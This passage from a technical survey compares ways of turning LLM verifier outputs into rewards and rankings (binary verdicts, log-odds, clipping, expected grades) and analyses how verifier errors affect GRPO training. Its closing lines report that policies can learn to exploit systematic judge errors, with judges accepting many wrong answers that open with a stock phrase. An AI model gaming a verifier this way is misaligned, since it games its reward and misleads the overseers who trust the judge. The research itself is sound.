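| Binary | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| T = 0.25 | 48.0 | 11.9 | 84.7 | 34.7 |
| T = 0.5 | 73.1 | 13.6 | 84.7 | 34.7 |
| T = 1 (probability) | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| T = 4 | 74.6 | 15.6 | 85.1 | 36.5 |
| T = 8 | 75.1 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 37.0 |
| T = 16 | 75.1 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 37.0 |
| T = 32 | 75.3 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 37.0 |
| Log-odds | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

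Reducing the scores to binary verdicts loses 11 to 43 percentage points compared with probabilities, while results with probabilities and log-odds differ by at most 1.5 points. Probabilities still differ enough to break the ties that binary verdicts produce. Gulati and Wunder left binary verdicts out of their main comparisons because the ties discard most of the ranking information.

Part of this gap comes from the measure's strict treatment of ties. When the task is only to find the best response, and a tie for first place earns partial credit, binary scores do much better with the stronger judge. With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, binary scores reached 95.0% accuracy and probabilities 96.6%. With Mistral-7B the gap was still large, at 68.1% for binary scores and 89.9% for probabilities.

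Temperature has little effect between 1 and 32. At T = 32, the results are within half a point of those for log-odds, as the straight-line approximation predicts. Low temperatures clearly hurt results only with Mistral-7B, whose scores are the most extreme. Rounding may be part of the reason, since at T = 0.25 the probability rounds to 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic when the log-odds are above about 9.

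Clipped log-odds did best in all four columns, but some of the margins are small. It ranked 8, 7, 2 and 29 more groups correctly than plain log-odds. Temperature scaling cannot reproduce this effect, because a high T approaches plain log-odds and lets extreme scores dominate again, while a low T flattens everything except scores near zero. The sigmoid also stays centred at zero, which works poorly when most of a group's scores are negative. Fu and colleagues moved the centre by subtracting a reference score, but Fan and colleagues did not test a sigmoid with an adjustable centre and width, so the results don't show whether hard limits are better than soft ones or whether adapting to the group is enough.

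Errors are harder to correct in pairs where the better response has fewer positive verdicts. Probabilities ranked between 0% and 15% of these pairs correctly, and clipped scores between 19% and 36%. Fan and colleagues could calculate G for about 6,900 pairs, counting each judge separately. Among those, clipping corrected 74 rankings and made 35 correct rankings wrong. G had favoured the worse response in 58 of the 74 corrected pairs.

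Most of the benefit comes from the upper bound. With that bound alone, the method ranked 1,004 of the 1,964 groups correctly across both judges and datasets, compared with 1,007 with both bounds. Halving the interval's width reduced Mistral-7B's result on PointRubric to 49.4%, while doubling it gave nearly the same results as plain log-odds.

Clipping did not always have an advantage. On a separate test portion of PointRubric, it raised Mistral-7B's result from 75.8% to 80.2%, but with Qwen3.6-27B it scored 81.0%, slightly below log-odds (81.6%) and probabilities (81.4%).

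Clipping also works better for sums of many scores than for a single score. Suppose four responses are graded on one criterion and have log-odds of −10, −8, −6 and −4. Every possible cut has the same total distance, so the procedure uses the lowest cut and sets the bounds at −10 and −6. The two best responses then tie at −6, and GRPO would give both an advantage of 0.90. A program choosing the best of the four would need the original log-odds to separate them.

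## The case for eliciting a graded score

Temperature scaling, clipping and logarithms all rescale the log-odds D, so none of them can help when D no longer varies with the quality of a response.

Supporters of graded scores argue for asking the verifier for a grade, because a yes/no question about correctness doesn't measure how good a proof is. A verifier certain that both a clumsy proof and an elegant one are correct should answer "yes" to both with equal confidence. Any gap between their log-odds may only reflect how easy each proof was to check.

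Printed grades are too coarse to separate responses reliably, even on a scale with many values. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, asked for scores from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the best of four candidates was almost always tied for first. Most proposals therefore use the probabilities the model assigns to all the grades instead of the single grade it prints.

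### The expected grade

Suppose a verifier grades responses from 1 to 5. Just before it prints a grade, it assigns a probability P(g) to each possible grade g. Once these probabilities have been rescaled to sum to 1, the expected grade is their weighted average:

expected grade = Σ g · P(g)

Two responses can have the same most likely grade but different expected grades:

| Response | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed grade | Expected grade |
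|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |

If a grade of 3 is a pass, both responses are certain to pass. A yes/no verifier that assessed them the same way would give both a probability of 1.

The verdict probability p is the expected grade on a two-level scale, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Longer scales can saturate too. If only two neighbouring grades, k and k + 1, have non-negligible probability, the expected grade is k plus the sigmoid of the difference between their logits. A very confident verifier's expected grades therefore form a staircase, flat near each whole number. A five-level scale has four steps where p has one, so it can still separate responses whose p values are all close to 0 or all close to 1.

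Averaging also discards information about how uncertain the grade is. A response with equal chances of a 1 and a 5 has the same expected grade as one that is certain to get a 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested a more cautious score, which subtracts from the average a measure of how far the grade might fall below it. This lowers the uncertain response to 1.59 and leaves the other at 3. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, the cautious score raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

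Each grade should be a single token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a model writes a grade such as 3.8 as several tokens, so the probability of the "3" depends partly on what the model might write after it. With whole-number grades, the verifier makes one choice, and averaging over the possible grades gives the values in between.

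### Evidence from preferences and search

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected grade was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of judge model, prompt and test set. On RewardBench, with grades from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, using the expected grade raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties explain nearly all of this gain. The most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and on those pairs the expected grade picked the better response 72% and 69% of the time. The accuracy measure already gives half credit for a tie, so breaking ties this way should add 3.7 and 6.7 points, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Differences in expected grade between tied responses were therefore informative, though far from reliable. Extending the scale to 99 levels did not make the expected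 grade more accurate for either model.

These comparisons keep the grading scale and change only how the program reads it. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) also changed the question in *Beyond Yes and No*. They used a language model to rank search results on eight collections of queries and scored each ranking by NDCG@10. This score is based on the top ten results and is higher when the most relevant ones come first, with 1 being perfect.

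| Question put to the model | How the score is read | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, yes or no? | Share of "yes" | 0.477 |
| Three labels, from "Not Relevant" to "Highly Relevant" | Expected grade | 0.499 |
| Rate from 0 to 2 | Expected grade | 0.477 |
| Rate from 0 to 4 | Expected grade | 0.502 |
| Rate from 0 to 4 | Log-likelihood of "4" alone | 0.499 |
| Rate from 0 to 4 | Printed grade | 0.445 |

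On one of the collections, many documents scored close to 1.0 with a two-label question even though they differed in relevance. The 0 to 4 scale spread their scores out.

The log-likelihood of the top grade alone worked almost as well as the expected grade, so most of the improvement over yes/no seems to come from offering intermediate grades rather than from averaging over them. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that seeing these options makes the model attend to finer differences. The labels also matter, since three verbal labels helped but a three-point numerical scale did not. Scales as long as 0–8 did about as well as 0–4, and longer ones did worse. Asking the model to print a grade, without reading the grade probabilities, did worse than using the yes/no probability.

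### How LLM-as-a-Verifier works

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* applies expected grades to AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Its verifier sees the task and two trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did. The prompt asks it to analyse both and then grade each on a 20-level scale, where the lowest grade means incorrect, the middle means borderline and the highest means correct. The grades are letters, so that each is a single token. The score of a trajectory τ on a task x is

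R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g P(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is the letter for grade g, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The innermost sum is the expected grade, and the outer sums average it over K repeated evaluations and C criteria. Programming tasks have three criteria: whether the work meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

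Repeating the evaluation averages out random variation between the verifier's written analyses, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. Splitting the question into criteria stops the verifier from basing its whole judgment on whichever aspect stands out most. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy on pairs of trajectories from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone reached between 75.2% and 76.4%, and combining them reached 78.3%.

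To choose among N candidates, the program rescales their scores to between 0 and 1 and gives candidate i σ(R_i − R_j) points for its comparison with candidate j. Each comparison gives a candidate between 0.27 and 0.73 points, depending on the size of the score difference as well as its sign.

Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. To reduce this number, the program arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. It then compares all the candidates with the k leaders. With three leaders, the two rounds take at most 74 comparisons. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, a random candidate succeeded 52.6% of the time, the shortened tournament's choice 66.2% and the full tournament's choice 67.4%.

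With the paper's usual settings of three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison requires 24 evaluations, and the verifier reads two long trajectories in each one. Comparing all ten pairs of five candidates would take 240 evaluations. Using a longer scale adds almost no computation, because the verifier still writes only one letter per trajectory.

### What the finer scale adds

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that raising G from 1 to 20 increased accuracy on pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%. A one-level scale could not rank anything, so G = 1 presumably means using only the most likely grade.

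The paper attributes the gain to better separation between the scores of correct and incorrect trajectories. It measures this separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the average difference between the scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799, which would raise accuracy from 78.1% to 78.8% if the differences were normally distributed.

Most of the remaining gain probably comes from avoiding ties, which count as errors because the successful trajectory must get a strictly higher score. When the judge printed its grades, 26.7% of comparisons were tied with one evaluation, and 5.5% were still tied after averaging 16 evaluations. Breaking those remaining ties at random would add nearly three percentage points to the judge's accuracy.

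One example shows the effect of ties clearly. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other agent gave up waiting, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and never checked its answer under the right conditions. In its written analyses the verifier consistently noticed this flaw, but described it mildly. The paper repeated the comparison 100 times:

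| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed grade, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Expected grades were right almost six times as often as printed ones, largely because the printed grades tied in 88 runs. Breaking those ties with a coin would give about 56 right answers, and reading the probabilities gives about 13 more per 100 runs than that. The longer scale added another 8, which could be chance, because a difference of that size between two sets of 100 runs is only about 1.3 standard errors.

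In this example, the printed grades never favoured the wrong trajectory, while the expected grades did so in 31 runs, a difference that the count of correct runs doesn't reflect. A program could treat a tie between printed grades as a sign of doubt and repeat the evaluation or ask a person. If the runs are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 16 printed-grade comparisons will not be a tie. Expected grades give an answer with fewer evaluations, which matters most when evaluations are expensive.

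### Reranking results

The complete method improved candidate selection on three agent benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and MedAgentBench contains tasks with simulated medical records. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average candidate | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
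| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 each from three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| MedAgentBench | 5 from Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | – |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench, or about three more tasks out of 89, and 25% on SWE-Bench. On SWE-Bench, it gained about seven tasks out of 500 over always using the best of the three models, which would have scored 76.8%.

These gains reflect the whole method, and choosing among several attempts usually beats a single attempt, so comparisons with other ways of choosing are more informative. They include another software benchmark and two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. V1 is an earlier method that compares candidates in pairs.

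| Method | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge grades each candidate alone | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| V1 | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

Simpler methods already achieved most of the improvement. The new method scored two points higher than V1 on software and four points higher on AIME, tied with it on HMMT, and used a third fewer comparisons. Its prompt and tournament also differ from V1's, so the results don't show how much the expected grade contributed.

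The robot videos discussed earlier come closer to testing degree, because one video in each pair shows more progress than the other. Using the expected grade from a single evaluation raised the share of pairs in which the better video was identified from 70.8% to 81.5%, and repeating the evaluation raised it to 87.4%. In another test, RoboReward-8B's grades differed from people's by 1.11 on average, and using its expected grades with eight repetitions reduced the difference to 0.72.

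A graded score can still reflect elapsed time rather than progress. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between a trajectory's step number and its score was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones. The paper takes the gap as evidence that the score detects stalled work. But a correlation of 0.769 means scores also rose fairly steadily in failed attempts. Some of those agents may have made progress before failing, but a steadily rising score is weak evidence that an attempt will succeed.

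### Reasoning before the verdict

Many verifiers write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make their scores less graded. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, using language models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They trained some Qwen2.5 models to answer "true" or "false" directly and others to reason first, using about 386,000 examples. The score was the verdict probability p, the share of probability given to "true". For another comparison, they forced the models trained to reason to answer at once, by supplying a single sentence saying that the reasoning was finished.

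The table shows results for the models with seven billion parameters. DL19 is one of five test sets based on the MS MARCO collection of search queries, and BRIGHT contains queries that take reasoning to match with the right passages. NDCG@10 scores are multiplied by 100.

| Reranker | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on DL19 | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 11.4% | 62.4 | 31.0 |
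| Trained to reason | Almost none | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning skipped | 21.4% | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained to reason, average of 8 runs | 20% | 59.2 | 30.7 |

With reasoning, nearly every score was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In one example, the query asked how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly explained how that differs from a broken one. In its reasoning, the model called the passage "somewhat relevant", but it had to choose between true and false, and it chose true with a probability of 0.999, which didn't reflect that intermediate judgment. The model trained to answer directly gave 0.374.

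When the model skipped its reasoning, it became worse at separating relevant from irrelevant passages on DL19 but better at ranking them, so poor classification doesn't explain why the rankings were worse with reasoning. The sigmoid cannot explain it either, because it preserves order. The information must have been missing from the log-odds or lost in rounding.

Averaging eight separate lines of reasoning restored many intermediate scores, because some runs accepted a borderline passage and others rejected it. This recovered most of the loss on BRIGHT but less than half on MS MARCO, and it takes eight times as much compute. Reasoning did, however, help the smallest model, whose BRIGHT result fell from 15.6 to 11.6 without it.

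Longer scales have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o graded single responses on RewardBench, written reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of the grade from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four models, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the expected grade was used as the score, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely grade was used. But reasoning helped smaller models when the prompt showed two responses and asked which was better.

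### Attempts to repair the loss

In August 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested whether better training could remove the disadvantage. They first found that it persisted in trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, with larger training sets, with reasoning examples from a stronger model, and with Llama as well as Qwen. They then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models:

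- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward that depended mainly on whether the final true or false verdict was correct.
- Graded labels from 0 to 4, written by Gemini-3-Pro. The final score was the average of the expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the verdict probability.
- A separate scorer, which received the query, the passage and the finished reasoning, and then only had to answer true or false.

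These are the NDCG@10 results on DL19 for three model sizes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning examples in the rows without a label, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote those in the rows marked "Gemini".

| Training | 0.6B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Reasoning, then GRPO | 67.9 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| Reasoning, separate scorer | 67.8 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
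| Reasoning (Gemini) | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Graded labels, direct answer (Gemini) | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Graded labels, reasoning (Gemini) | 65.9 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

Every repair helped on this test set, but none made reasoning as good as a direct answer trained on the same kind of labels. After GRPO, the reasoning models classified passages at least as accurately as the direct models in eight of nine comparisons, but ranked them slightly worse in all nine. This is consistent with the reward, which was the same for every correct "true" and so did not train the policy to separate highly relevant passages from barely relevant ones.

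Graded labels gave the best results overall and improved both reasoning and direct-answer models. With reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points over the Gemini version without grades; with direct answers, it gained 3.4 points. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model's labels. Even with graded labels, reasoning trailed direct answers by 2.0 to 11.3 points on DL19 and a similar test set, DL20.

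Small differences in the table are hard to interpret. DL19 has only 43 queries, and when Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter direct model three times, it averaged 71.9 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The 69.9 in the table is at the low end of this range, so GRPO's real deficit at that size may be larger than the apparent 0.3 points.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give its verdict both before and after its reasoning. The program could then rank passages by the probabilities at either position.

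| Verdict used for ranking | DL19 | DL20 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the reasoning | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |

The two verdicts had identical text, so Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning between them. Copying could also contribute, because the first verdict is already in context when the model gives the second, and the model was trained to give the same answer both times. Copying alone could make the second probability more extreme and less informative. A control with unrelated text between the verdicts would help separate the two effects.

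Chen, Liu and colleagues' broader explanation is that a verifier's internal state represents relevance more finely than its written reasoning can. They present this as a heuristic, and it does not prove that the loss of detail is unavoidable. In their experiments, the model that gave the final verdict could still read the original passage, so it could recover details that the reasoning had left out. They did not test training losses designed for ranking, or scorers that draw more freely on the model's internal state.

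The probe does suggest an alternative, which is to ask for the score before the explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) tried both orders with a judge that graded text from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed better with people's when they came before the explanation. The judge could also stop after the score, which cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10.

These results may not extend to verifying difficult answers. In both passage-ranking studies, people had graded the MS MARCO passages on several levels of relevance, so NDCG gave credit for ranking more relevant passages above less relevant ones. A mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, and a verifier may have to work through the solution to tell. Zhang and colleagues had good results from averaging the verdict over 32 chains of reasoning, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* also prompts the model for analysis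 before the grades.

### Access to token probabilities

Computing an expected grade requires the verifier's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples. Its own verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which cover a 20-letter scale only if all of them are grade letters.

Reasoning makes the probabilities harder to find, because the text may contain other numbers before the grade. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes a program that searches for the word "Score" to avoid mistaking the digit in "Step 2" for a grade. If a grade is missing from the top 20, the program assigns it a probability of 0.00001. Such assumed probabilities barely affect an expected grade, because a very unlikely grade contributes almost nothing to the average, but they affect log-odds much more.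 If "no" is missing from the list, D must be large, but its recorded value depends on the assumed probability.

For closed models, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* suggests a workaround. GPT-5.5 analyses two trajectories and prints grades from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the trajectories and the analysis, and the expected grades are calculated from its token probabilities. With one evaluation, the workaround was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's printed grades. But the printed grades tied in 10.9% of comparisons, and the paper's description implies that ties counted as errors. If so, breaking ties at random would have raised the printed grades' accuracy to about 80.4%. With 16 evaluations, the same correction would bring the printed grades to 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for the workaround.

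The expected grades therefore did no better than chance on the tied pairs in this test, unlike in the RewardBench comparison. The analysis does seem to have helped, since Gemini alone reached only 74.7% with one evaluation.

Another way to avoid ties without token probabilities is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%, and the effective rate of correct choices rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates. A comparison also shows only which response is better, so a reward for a single response has to be built from many comparisons.

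## What each score does when the verifier is confidently wrong

A verifier that gives a correct response log-odds of −8 is confidently wrong. The response gets a binary reward of 0 and a probability close to 0, like any other firmly rejected response. Log-odds restore the differences among rejected responses, which follows from arithmetic. Supporters of log-odds also claim that, among these responses, higher log-odds indicate better ones, which is an empirical claim about the verifier.

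### Differences among rejected responses

Suppose that exactly one of the four rejected responses discussed earlier, with log-odds from −10 to −4, is correct. With log-odds rewards in GRPO, the correct response gets an advantage of +1.34 if its log-odds are −4, but −1.34, the lowest in the group, if they are −10. If the log-odds of rejected responses are unrelated to correctness, these advantages cancel out over many groups and only add noise.

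If a verifier is calibrated, responses with higher log-odds are more likely to be correct, even when the log-odds are negative. This may not hold when the verifier is confidently wrong, because it is then miscalibrated. For example, a verifier given a wrong reference answer would reject every correct response with high confidence, and the rejected response with the highest log-odds might be the one closest to the wrong reference. Training on log-odds would then move the policy towards the wrong answer.

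A direct test would be to collect rejected responses, check them independently, and count how often a correct one has higher log-odds than an incorrect one. A result near 50% would mean the differences in log-odds don't help distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. The order of responses is the same under log-odds and probabilities, so the test would apply to both.

The closest evidence is Fan and colleagues' earlier result on pairs in which the better response received fewer positive verdicts. Clipped log-odds ranked more of these pairs correctly than probabilities did, so they kept some information that the verdicts lost, but most pairs stayed in the wrong order. Fan and colleagues do not report results for unclipped log-odds on these pairs, and each total combines several criteria, so the result does not show whether log-odds are informative within a single wrong verdict.

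### One wrong verdict among five criteria

When a response is scored on several criteria, a confident error on one can outweigh correct verdicts on all the others. Suppose response A meets all five criteria, but the verifier wrongly rejects it on the last, giving log-odds of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −20. Response B meets only three and scores 4, 4, 4, −3 and −3.

| Score, summed over criteria | A | B | Preferred |
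|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4 | 3 | A |
| p | 3.93 | 3.04 | A |
| p at T = 4 | 2.93 | 2.83 | A |
| p at T = 8 | 2.57 | 2.68 | B |
| D | −4 | 6 | B |
| D clipped to between −4 and 4 | 12 | 6 | A |
| log p | −20.07 | −6.15 | B |
| −log(1 − p) | 16.07 | 12.15 | A |

The log-odds total would rank the responses wrongly even if the verdict of −20 were right, because A would still meet four criteria and B only three. The reward log p has no floor either, so it fails in the same way. Reversing all the signs turns the error into a false acceptance. A response that meets no criteria but scores 20 on one of them is then compared with a response that meets two. Log-odds and −log(1 − p) both rank this pair wrongly, but log p ranks it correctly.

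Softening the sigmoid gives the extreme score more influence again. A and B score the same on the first three criteria, so A wins only if its lead on the fourth (4 against −3) is larger than its deficit on the fifth (−20 against −3).

| T | A's lead on the fourth criterion | A's deficit on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.314 |
| 8 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| 32 | 0.055 | 0.128 |

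At T = 1, log-odds of −3 and −20 both give probabilities close to 0, so the extreme score counts very little against A. Raising the temperature moves those two probabilities apart and narrows the gap between an ordinary acceptance and an ordinary rejection. The preference switches from A to B just below T = 5. At very high temperatures, the ratio of A's lead to its deficit approaches that of the log-odds gaps, 7 to 17.

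Clipping avoids this as long as its lower bound is well above −20. Fan and colleagues' group-based clipping would not help if A and B were the only responses, because it would treat the single −20 as the low cluster and set its lower bound there. Adding a third response with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −3 would move the bound to −3 and put A ahead.

Fan and colleagues found a milder case in real scores. One response met three of six criteria and another met only one. Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged that neither met a particular criterion, but it was more confident about the better response, which it scored −6.25, than about the worse one, which it scored −4.125. This difference put the worse response ahead when the researchers clipped only high scores. A lower bound of −3.75 made the two scores equal and restored the correct order. Such cases were too rare for the lower bound to make a statistically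 significant difference overall.

### One extreme score in a GRPO group

When each response has a single score, group normalisation limits the effect of a confidently wrong one. In a group of four, no advantage can be larger than 1.73 in either direction, however extreme the log-odds. But an extreme score still shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the other responses. Suppose a group has log-odds of −20, −2, 2 and 4, and only the verdict at −20 is wrong. The mean is −4, so the response at −2 gets a positive advantage of about 0.21, even though the verifier correctly judged it to be wrong.

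| Reward | D = −20 | D = −2 | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| p | −1.13 | −0.86 | +0.88 | +1.11 |
| p at T = 4 | −1.54 | −0.20 | +0.68 | +1.07 |
| D | −1.69 | +0.21 | +0.63 | +0.84 |
| D clipped to between −4 and 4 | −1.26 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 |

Every reward makes the correct response, scored −20, less likely. Using log-odds as the reward also makes the incorrect response scored −2 more likely, because the score of −20 lowers the group's mean to −4.

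A false acceptance has the opposite effect. Suppose the response at 12 is wrong in the earlier group with log-odds of 12, 8, 4 and −4. A binary reward reinforces it as strongly as the correct responses at 8 and 4. A log-odds reward reinforces it more than either and makes the correct response at 4 less likely.

### Random errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model errors in binary rewards with two rates. The false positive rate, ρ₀, is the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect response, and the false negative rate, ρ₁, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. In the basic model these rates are the same for all prompts and responses, which gives

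average observed reward = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward + ρ₀

The constant ρ₀ does not affect the expected policy gradient. The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ shrinks the gradient but, if positive, leaves its direction unchanged. This factor is Youden's index, the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, over a whole training run, incorrect answers die out if the index is positive, and verifier errors mainly change how long this takes. If the index is negative, incorrect answers take over.

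A penalty for drifting from the initial policy makes random errors more harmful. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy favours correct responses over incorrect ones by a factor of exp(1/β) under true rewards, but only exp((1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/β) under noisy ones. This is consistent with a survey of 58 studies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when there is a drift penalty or a fixed training budget.

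Log-odds rewards can be worse than binary rewards when the verifier is more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. Suppose a verifier has the same error rate, e, on correct and incorrect responses. Its right verdicts have log-odds of 4 or −4, and its wrong ones have log-odds of 20 or −20. The average log-odds are then 4 − 24e for correct responses and the negative of this for incorrect ones. Log-odds rewards therefore favour incorrect responses when more than one verdict in six is wrong, while binary rewards do so only when more than half are wrong. If the verifier were instead less confident when wrong, with log-odds of 2 or −2 for wrong verdicts and 12 or −12 for right ones, log-odds rewards would still favour correct responses at an error rate of 80%.

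### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction turns the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true one:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. High error rates make the denominator small and the corrected rewards very noisy.

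The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by ρ₁ (here 0.2) if the verifier accepts the response and by ρ₁ − 1 (here −0.8) if the verifier rejects it. These weights average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

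Both corrections only shift and rescale the observed reward, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, and the forward correction does not subtract the group mean either. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead divides by an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have had without errors. The estimated variance can be negative, so the method sets a minimum for it.

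Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by using a small language model, TinyV, to recheck a random 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. For example, if the checker accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 12 of the 60 it rechecks, there are about 120 false negatives, and the false negative rate ρ₁ is 120/520, or 23%. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer.

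The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics test sets, with one attempt per problem. "Rechecking" means that TinyV could overturn rejections but did not otherwise affect the update.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
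| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rechecking | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rechecking and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. When the models had eight attempts per problem, it was ahead for only two of the four. Three of the four models did worse with rechecking alone than with the rule-based checker, and Llama did worse with a language model as the judge than it had before training.

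It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting errors. Neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong. The backward correction gives the same update as RLOO on the uncorrected rewards, apart from a constant factor, and the forward correction amounts to subtracting a fixed baseline. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant doesn't affect the expected gradient, but argue that it matters in practice because of small batches, clipping and the drift penalty. Their main comparisons lack an uncorrected run without GRPO's normalisation, which would separate the effect of the correction from the effect of removing the normalisation.

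The corrections produced their largest gain in an experiment where the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Youden's index was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35, but uncorrected GRPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The backward correction changes only the normalisation and the scale, so these probably account for much of the difference.

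### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't exploit random errors, but real verifiers often repeat the same mistakes. Cai and colleagues cite measurements in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

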